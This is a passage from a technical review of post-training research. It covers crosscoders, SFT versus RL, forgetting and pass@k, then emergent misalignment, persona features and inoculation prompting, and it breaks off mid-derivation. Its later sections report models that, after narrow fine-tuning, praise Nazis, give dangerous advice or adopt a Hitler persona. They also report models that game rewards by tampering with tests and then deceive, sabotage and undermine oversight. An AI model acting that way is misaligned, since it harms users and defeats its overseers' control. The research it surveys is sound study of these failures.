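With $\lambda = 0.3$, a feature of length 1 in the assistant gets a vector of length 0.85. If the same feature has length 0.1 in the base model, its vector there shrinks to zero. The feature then appears to exist only in the assistant, although tuning merely strengthened it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

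Another artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a shared feature adds $1+1$ to the penalty. A base-only feature and an assistant-only feature together add the same amount, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

To detect both problems, they took each supposedly new feature and asked how well it could help to explain the base model's activity after all. If $f(x)$ is the feature's strength on text $x$ and $d$ its vector in the assistant, the best scaling factor for the base model is

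$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d - h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The ratio of the base model's factor to the assistant's is near zero for a feature specific to the assistant and near one for a shared feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as assistant-only, but most failed a test based on this ratio. Minder's group then fitted a crosscoder that keeps only a limited number of the strongest features instead of penalizing length, and most of its assistant-only features passed.

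Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?", and another responded when the user stated something false. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. That fits Laubrock's finding that much of the change happens between the user's text and the answer.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features help explain why the two models' predictions differ. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activity, passed the result through the assistant's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the assistant's own. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the more assistant-specific half of the features in the improved crosscoder closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

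Even the improved method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. Suppose an old feature starts responding to harmful requests in the assistant but not in the base model. Because the crosscoder uses one code for both models, it needs an entry with a long vector for the assistant and none for the base model, just as it would for a new feature. Galichin's group and Minder's group could therefore be describing the same change, the first as drift and the second as an assistant-only feature. Checking whether an assistant-only feature's direction matches one in an autoencoder fitted to the base model would help separate the two cases.

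Researchers may mostly find reuse because reused features are easier to interpret, an opposite bias that Marks and colleagues call a streetlight effect. This is especially likely with an autoencoder fitted to a base model, because anything in the assistant that the autoencoder's features cannot express ends up in the reconstruction error, which nobody has labelled.

In Minder's experiments, the crosscoder's features captured the start of a response better than the rest. All the features together closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the assistant's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Among the features the improved crosscoder found, the most assistant-specific were about as easy to interpret as the others, which is evidence against the streetlight worry. But this result doesn't cover the activity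 the crosscoder missed, where any unfamiliar concepts would be most likely to remain.

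## Comparisons of supervised, preference and reinforcement training

Comparing an assistant with its base model shows only the combined effect of its training, so the method, the data or both could explain any change. To separate these effects, researchers train copies of the same model with different methods, keeping everything else as similar as they can.

### How the updates differ

Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 20% of the time and something else 20% of the time. If each response $y$ has its own score $z_y$, with $p(y) \propto e^{z_y}$, one small training step changes the scores in proportion to

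$$\text{SFT: } \mathbf{1}[y=y^*] - p(y) \qquad\quad \text{RL: } p(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big) \qquad\quad \text{DPO: } \pm\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Here $y^*$ is the example response, $\bar r$ is the model's average reward, and $m$ is how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown since training began. In DPO, the sign is plus for the chosen response and minus for the rejected one. The table shows the first step with $\beta = 0.1$. "Canberra" is the example response, the chosen response and the only answer that gets a reward, which is 1. "Sydney" is the rejected response.

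| Method | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| RL (average step) | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The RL changes are the SFT changes multiplied by 0.2, the probability that the model gives the right answer. If that probability were one in a million, SFT would still raise the score of "Canberra" by almost the maximum amount, while RL would hardly ever sample the answer. DPO changes only the scores of the two listed responses, and it would widen the gap between two wrong answers in the same way. In a real network, shared weights also spread these changes to other responses and prompts.

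In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same relation to describe SFT as a kind of RL with a badly designed reward, which is largest for the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They multiplied each token's loss by the token's probability to remove this effect. Training with this change outperformed standard SFT on several difficult math and code benchmarks.

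The rejected responses in DPO can also matter a great deal. *Olmo 3* reports that continuing SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered scores on every evaluation, whereas DPO on the same responses paired with rejected ones improved the model.

### Generalizing to new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule in words, so the test partly measured whether the model followed instructions.

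| Accuracy under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model probably kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, since a fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a loss of spatial ability alone. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation, attributing much of SFT's apparent failure to training on one fixed instruction template. When the training data included varied prompts and worked-out reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed RL on the paper's benchmarks.

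RL also had an advantage in Chu's set-up because the model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text version of the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, and by 0.48 points with a single round.

The amount of training data also affects comparisons of SFT and RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks from other fields. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did worse, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT was given as many responses as RL had used, about 138,000 including some 98,000 with wrong answers, it generalized about as well. The best mixture did better than RL, but 90% of its responses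 came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model discovers through RL, but not that a model could have discovered it through SFT alone.

Some of these scores probably measure answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a model tuned on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the last model must usually have failed to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Like Chu's card and navigation scores, these results measure performance and do not show whether the models represented anything differently.

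### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT and RL, with dozens of settings for each, to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

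To find out why SFT caused more forgetting than RL, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the task had many perfect solutions. The network forgot more of an earlier task, recognizing clothes, when training moved its predictions on the new task further from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. This relationship was the same for SFT and RL and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. When they calculated the perfect solution closest to the original network and used it as the target for SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL.

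Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own outputs and penalizes wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. Models trained only to imitate their own correct answers kept their old abilities about as well as models trained with full RL. Models that were penalized for wrong answers, but trained only on outside examples, lost about as much of their old abilities as models trained with SFT. Training on the model's own outputs therefore explains why RL causes less forgetting, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families.

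The difference is harder to see in released models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, minus the number expected from guessing. Reasoning training on base models generally caused little forgetting, and SFT and RL behaved so similarly that the paper analysed them together. The training recipes differed in many ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers can choose SFT data that avoids most of the forgetting.

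A model can also stop answering questions correctly without losing the underlying knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to forget a great deal in many subjects, but Harmon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model following prompts poorly. It sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

### How many weights change

If RL keeps a model's predictions close to the original model's, it might also change fewer of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each training stage. RL and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. Repeating the training while updating only those weights produced almost the same model.

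However, much of this sparsity comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that a weight $w$ changes only if

$$|\Delta w| \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}$$

A weight of 0.02 would need to change by about 0.00008 for the change to register. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives $3 \times 10^{-6}$ as a typical learning rate for RL, which makes most steps far too small. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, performance was the same and the sparsity disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL, unlike SFT, also tends to avoid changing the weights that matter most to the structure of the pretrained matrices, and that rounding only amplifies this tendency.

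The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), RL on only 13 added parameters (26 bytes in total) brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on school mathematics problems. SFT did not work well with so few. An update this small must mostly redirect what the model already had, as must the very short programs that adapted Olmo 3. But when an update covers billions of weights, its sparsity does not show whether it built a new concept or left the old ones as they were.

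### Toxic output after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a concept directly. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the activity of GPT2-medium, a small base model, and it was right 94% of the time. They then looked for neurons that write in the probe's direction. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

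$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $a$ is the activation function. Several of the vectors $v_i$ closest to the probe's direction promoted insults or obscenities.

DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, even in the toxic neurons, where $k_i$ and $v_i$ both had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals. Small changes across earlier layers shifted $x$ so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_i$ by ten for seven of these neurons, toxicity rose back to 0.458.

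Later work confirmed only part of this explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) gave the toxic neurons in several untuned models the activity they had after DPO. This accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must have other causes. The training data were also unusual, because Lee's group had used the probe itself to steer the model into producing the toxic examples. Pairs written by people might have changed the network differently. Even so, the group's experiment is good evidence for the re-routing account, since the model kept components that could produce toxic text but used them less.

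Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, extended the comparison to SFT, with sycophancy and repetitive text as their examples. They selected neurons that distinguish, say, sycophantic responses from others, and found the few directions $U$ along which those neurons' activity $\phi$ mainly varies. They then approximated the probability of the behaviour by

$$p \approx \sigma\big(b\cdot(U^\top \phi + \tau)\big)$$

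Wang and colleagues call it rewriting when training changes the directions $U$. They call it reweighting when training keeps $U$ but changes how often the model's activity falls in the relevant region, or changes the weights $b$ and threshold $\tau$ that link this activity to behaviour. SFT changed the directions substantially, while reward-based training largely preserved them. The training method may not fully explain this difference, because SFT also tends to move a model's predictions further. A fair test would compare SFT and RL models whose predictions had moved equally far.

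Preference training and RL sometimes change a model's representations. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared SFT with DPO on matched data in models that take images as input, and reports that DPO improved their visual representations more. In Chu's card game, RL likewise made the model better at recognizing the cards, while SFT made it worse. Toxicity was already easy to read from GPT-2's activity before DPO, so improving that representation would have helped little. In the card game, a model that recognizes a card poorly gets less reward until its representation of the card improves.

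### Whether RL adds abilities

The dispute over RL and reasoning depends heavily on a measure called pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards by whether they solved each problem within $k$ attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, code and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. The base model also solved nearly every competition problem that the RL model could solve, and gave the RL model's solutions a high probability.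 Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find existing solutions more often without adding new ones. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised performance at every $k$.

But a model can score well on pass@$k$ for large $k$ without being able to solve problems reliably. Suppose that a base model solves every problem in a test 1% of the time, and that after RL it solves 80% of the problems 90% of the time and the rest never. RL has raised pass@1 from 1% to 72% but lowered pass@256 from 92% to 80%. The base model covers more problems in 256 attempts, although it fails 99% of the time on each of them.

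With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes the measure at large $k$ for this reason. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

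A model can learn to solve new problems even while its average pass@256 falls. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), further RL on problems that the model can already solve does almost nothing to raise pass@$k$ at large $k$ and tends to reduce it. These losses can outweigh gains on other problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts did become solvable during training, though luck could account for part of this. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, even without training. A second batch of attempts by the base model would show how many problems become "solvable" by chance.

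*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 puzzles from a family called Manufactoria-HAS. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After RL in several stages on 742 similar puzzles, it could solve all 100 test puzzles. Luck cannot explain this result, because with no success in 12,800 attempts, the original success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. RL may still have amplified extremely rare solutions, but for practical purposes the model had gained an ability.

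Longer RL training can also help. ProRL, the best-known study of it, found continued gains on some difficult tasks but, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, plateaus on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that each side is right about a different phase of training. In its account, early RL concentrates on solutions that are already likely, which narrows the range of solutions the model produces, and prolonged RL can then raise the probability of rarer ones.

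Some of the new abilities are new combinations of old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine a given set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models learned to handle larger sets and expression structures that they had not seen in training. Skills that a model lacks entirely seem harder to acquire. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed eight basic operations, a third of the total, from the RL data. RL on the rest did not enable the model to solve problems that required the missing operations.

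In late 2026 the dispute is narrower but still open. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) attributes the conflicting results to a bias towards what a model learns early in a training run. Few recent studies deny that, under the right conditions, RL can make a model regularly produce solutions that were previously unreachable in practice. The studies disagree about how often ordinary training does this, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is unclear to what extent RL can teach completely new skills.

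Pass@$k$ only counts correct answers, so it can't show whether RL creates concepts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It found directions that make a base model show particular reasoning behaviours, then used a trained reasoning model's activity to decide when to add each one. This recovered much of the improvement from RL, but less of the improvement from SFT on another model's reasoning. RL seems mainly to have taught those models when to use behaviours they already had, while SFT changed the behaviours themselves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL improved arithmetic by changing the output distribution, not how the model represents its own errors.

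### From mathematics to instructions

Unlike problems in mathematics and code, most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check, so RL must rely on a reward model or another judge, which can favour style over substance. Where a program can check whether a response followed an instruction, pass@$k$ is even less informative, because an untrained network can satisfy some of these instructions by accident.

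RL on mathematics may also depend on a model's ability to follow instructions more than it teaches that ability. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to their base Llama model, every run failed. The model's rambling responses rarely contained an answer that the checking program could find, so there was almost nothing to reward. RL works on some other base models, particularly the Qwen2.5 family used in much of this research, but their pretraining data seem to have included conversations.

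The findings about forgetting should carry over better, since Shenfeld's experiments included science questions and tool use, and the reason RL stays close to the original model does not depend on the subject. The studies of toxicity and sycophancy are more relevant to the concepts behind an assistant's conduct than any mathematics score. Both studies suggest that preference and reward training mostly change how a model uses existing representations. Neither tested a concept of instructions. A direct test would apply all three methods to the same base model, using the same everyday requests, and track how the model represents those requests.

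## Narrow fine-tuning experiments: what a set of examples teaches beyond itself

Comparisons of training methods mostly measure how well a model does on its training task and related ones. But a set of examples can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to what the examples are about. In a mild case, Hewitt's models fine-tuned on poems could also write recipes. In 2025, researchers began to report stranger cases, in which fine-tuning an assistant on a narrow dataset seemed to change its whole character.

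### Insecure code and old bird names

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trained model went on to praise Nazis, lie about factual questions and give dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. The spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

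Two control datasets narrowed the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control had the same answers as the original data, learning to write vulnerable code cannot by itself have caused the misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

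Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

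Weakened refusal training is not enough to explain why fine-tuning on wrong answers makes an assistant misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, on wrong answers. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same kind of fine-tuning.

Betley's group also ran an experiment with no moral content, in which they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that the model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training only on bird names had changed what the model treated as the present.

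### The persona explanation as a Bayesian update

Marks and colleagues explain both results with their persona selection model, in which training makes the Assistant more like whatever character would have written the examples. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is more likely than most to wish people harm, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

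Suppose that before training the model gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code 50% of the time, and a benign one 1% of the time. After one such example, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{insecure code}) = \frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.01\times 0.5 + 0.99\times 0.01} = \frac{0.0050}{0.0149} \approx 34\%$$

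If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters were equally likely to write it, the probability would stay at 1%. The calculation therefore explains why the same answers had such different effects in the main experiment and the control.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation describes an ideal observer. None of these experiments tests whether gradient descent updates a model in this way, and there are reasons to doubt that it does so exactly. If each example counted as independent evidence, the odds after $n$ examples would be $\frac{1}{99}\times 50^n$, which gives a probability of 96% after two examples and near certainty after four. Yet real models train on thousands of examples and still answer many questions normally. The control would also be extremely sensitive to small differences in likelihood. If a malicious character were just 1.2 times as likely as a benign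 one to write the requested code, the probability of a malicious character would pass 50% after 26 examples. A network also keeps changing when developers train it on the same data several times, although an ideal observer would learn nothing from the repeats.

The analogy has had a more direct test with prompts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler, in question-and-answer form, into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. After five to ten facts the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. In the simplest Bayesian account, if each fact is $R$ times as likely from the new character as from the old one, the new character's probability after $n$ facts is

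$$P(n) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + n\log R\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. This is an S-shaped curve. If $R$ were 10 and the curve reached 50% at six facts, as it roughly did in the experiment, $p_0$ would be about one in a million. Berczi and colleagues found that a related model of changing beliefs fits their curve. But the model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the result supports a Bayesian account of how a model reads its context and leaves fine-tuning open.

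### Persona features and persona vectors

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already knows, representations of that character should become more active. Wang and colleagues looked for such representations using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, fitted to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They then added each of these features to the original model's activity to see which ones caused misalignment.

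The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, and on "jailbreak" prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona without rules. Wang's group named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The rise in its activity was enough to distinguish every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features in the top ten relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

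Subtracting the feature is the more informative test because it is done on models that training made misaligned. But subtraction could push the feature's activity below its original level, which might suppress bad behaviour even if the increase during fine-tuning had not caused it. Returning the feature to exactly its pre-fine-tuning level would be a stricter test.

The features also have different effects, so they do not amount to a single evil character. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Different training sets raised different combinations of features, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

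Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding single features made aligned models misbehave at rates of up to 62%, and steering also returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misbehavior. The group searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the claim that the concepts come from pretraining. But the autoencoder was fitted to pretraining text, so, as in the comparisons of base models and assistants, the results don't rule out that fine-tuning also added something new.

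Chen and colleagues (2025) found comparable directions, called persona vectors, without such a dictionary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Chen's group gave a model system prompts telling it to be evil or kind and took the difference in its average activity. According to Marks and colleagues, this gave vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and adding a vector produced the matching behaviour. The evil vector could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text about those subjects.

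System prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning data all shifted activity along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works like conditioning on evidence. The result shows that prompts and training can act through a shared representation, but they could change it according to different rules.

### Inoculation prompting

If the context of an example determines what it implies about the Assistant, developers should be able to change what a model learns without changing the answers in its training data. Two groups tested this in October 2025 and called the method inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then left it out when they tested the model.

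In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model used both Spanish and capitals for all kinds of requests. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite result.

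They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The effect depended on the prompt's wording. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also reduced misaligned answers, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

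The persona explanation doesn't easily account for one of the three datasets, which consisted of unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also made the model misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd preferences as signs of malign intent, which would explain why the "evil assistant" prompt helped here too. But few people would have expected unpopular tastes to be evidence of malice, so this seems more like an explanation after the fact than a prediction.

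Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used data with faults that could arise in ordinary development. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" during training reduced this cheating when they later tested the model without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every program in the training data hard-coded the answer. In other experiments, the method reduced sycophancy, toxic language and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

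Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. SFT pushes less towards a response that is already likely, so if an instruction raises an example's probability from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Tan's group also taught a model arbitrary associations, such as that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and found that a prompt relying on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

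Surprise cannot be the full explanation. None of Wichers's instructions made the Qwen base model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that prompts meant to inoculate against emergent misalignment often failed to bring out the bad behaviour in untrained models, possibly because the models refused to follow them. The method is also sensitive to small changes. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the protection.

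### Misalignment that depends on context

Inoculation might teach a model to behave badly in a particular context instead of preventing it from learning bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding cues from the training data to the usual test questions. One cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. Another presented the question as material for a class, which resembles the control data in which users asked for insecure code.

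| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, requested insecure code | Class material | Near zero | 7.1% |
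| GPT-4o, requested insecure code | Class material | Near zero | 0.3% |

The fourth row qualifies the original result. Asking for the insecure code almost eliminated the effect in GPT-4o, but some of it remained in GPT-4.1. The persona explanation can account for this if the two characters were not quite equally likely to write the requested code, or if the model learns a separate character for each kind of context. But if it learns separate characters, no single Assistant's traits predict its behaviour everywhere.

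Inoculated models had similar weaknesses. After training on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under some benign system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, Dubiński's group trained it on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When trained without this instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time if a question used the same formatting as the biographical examples. When trained with it, the model almost never did so unless the instruction was present, which raised the rate to close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona, because the model had partly learned to associate the behaviour with the words of the prompt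 instead of their meaning.

When only 5% of the training data was malicious, Wang's group found no misaligned answers in their tests, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 5% insecure code misbehaves when asked for a Python string. The feature's activity may therefore have reflected a real change that the standard questions did not reveal.

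### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

In the experiments described so far, the models learned from written examples of bad behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers about health, law or cars, or for insecure code, and it too became broadly misaligned. It sometimes took on another identity in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". A score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang's group infers that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

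Developers sometimes reward bad behavior by accident. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by tampering with the tests for a program. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The researchers hinted to a pretrained model how it could game its rewards, then applied reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and to sabotage work.

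Prompts that strictly forbade hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. This fits the persona explanation well, since a character who cheats against clear orders is probably less trustworthy than one who cheats when nobody has objected. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment, substantially so according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since used this form of inoculation in training its own models. The same study found that later training on human preferences could leave misalignment that appeared only in some contexts, as in Dubiński's experiments with ordinary chats.

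Wang's group got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers to their main test questions, but it deceived, made things up and undermined oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was again more active. The behaviours that spread from reward hacking therefore differ between studies, and a test designed to detect villainous answers can miss some of them.

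Inoculation may also work better in reinforcement learning than in SFT, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

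### Explanations without a persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data and can be explained without an evil persona. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each question and the average training prompt. Questions closer to the average training prompt tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

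A simplified calculation shows why distance should matter. Take one layer whose output is $Wx$, and a training prompt with activity $\mu$. A gradient step changes the weights by $\Delta W = \eta\,\delta\,\mu^\top$, where $\delta$ is the change in output that would lower the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For any other prompt $x$, the output then changes by

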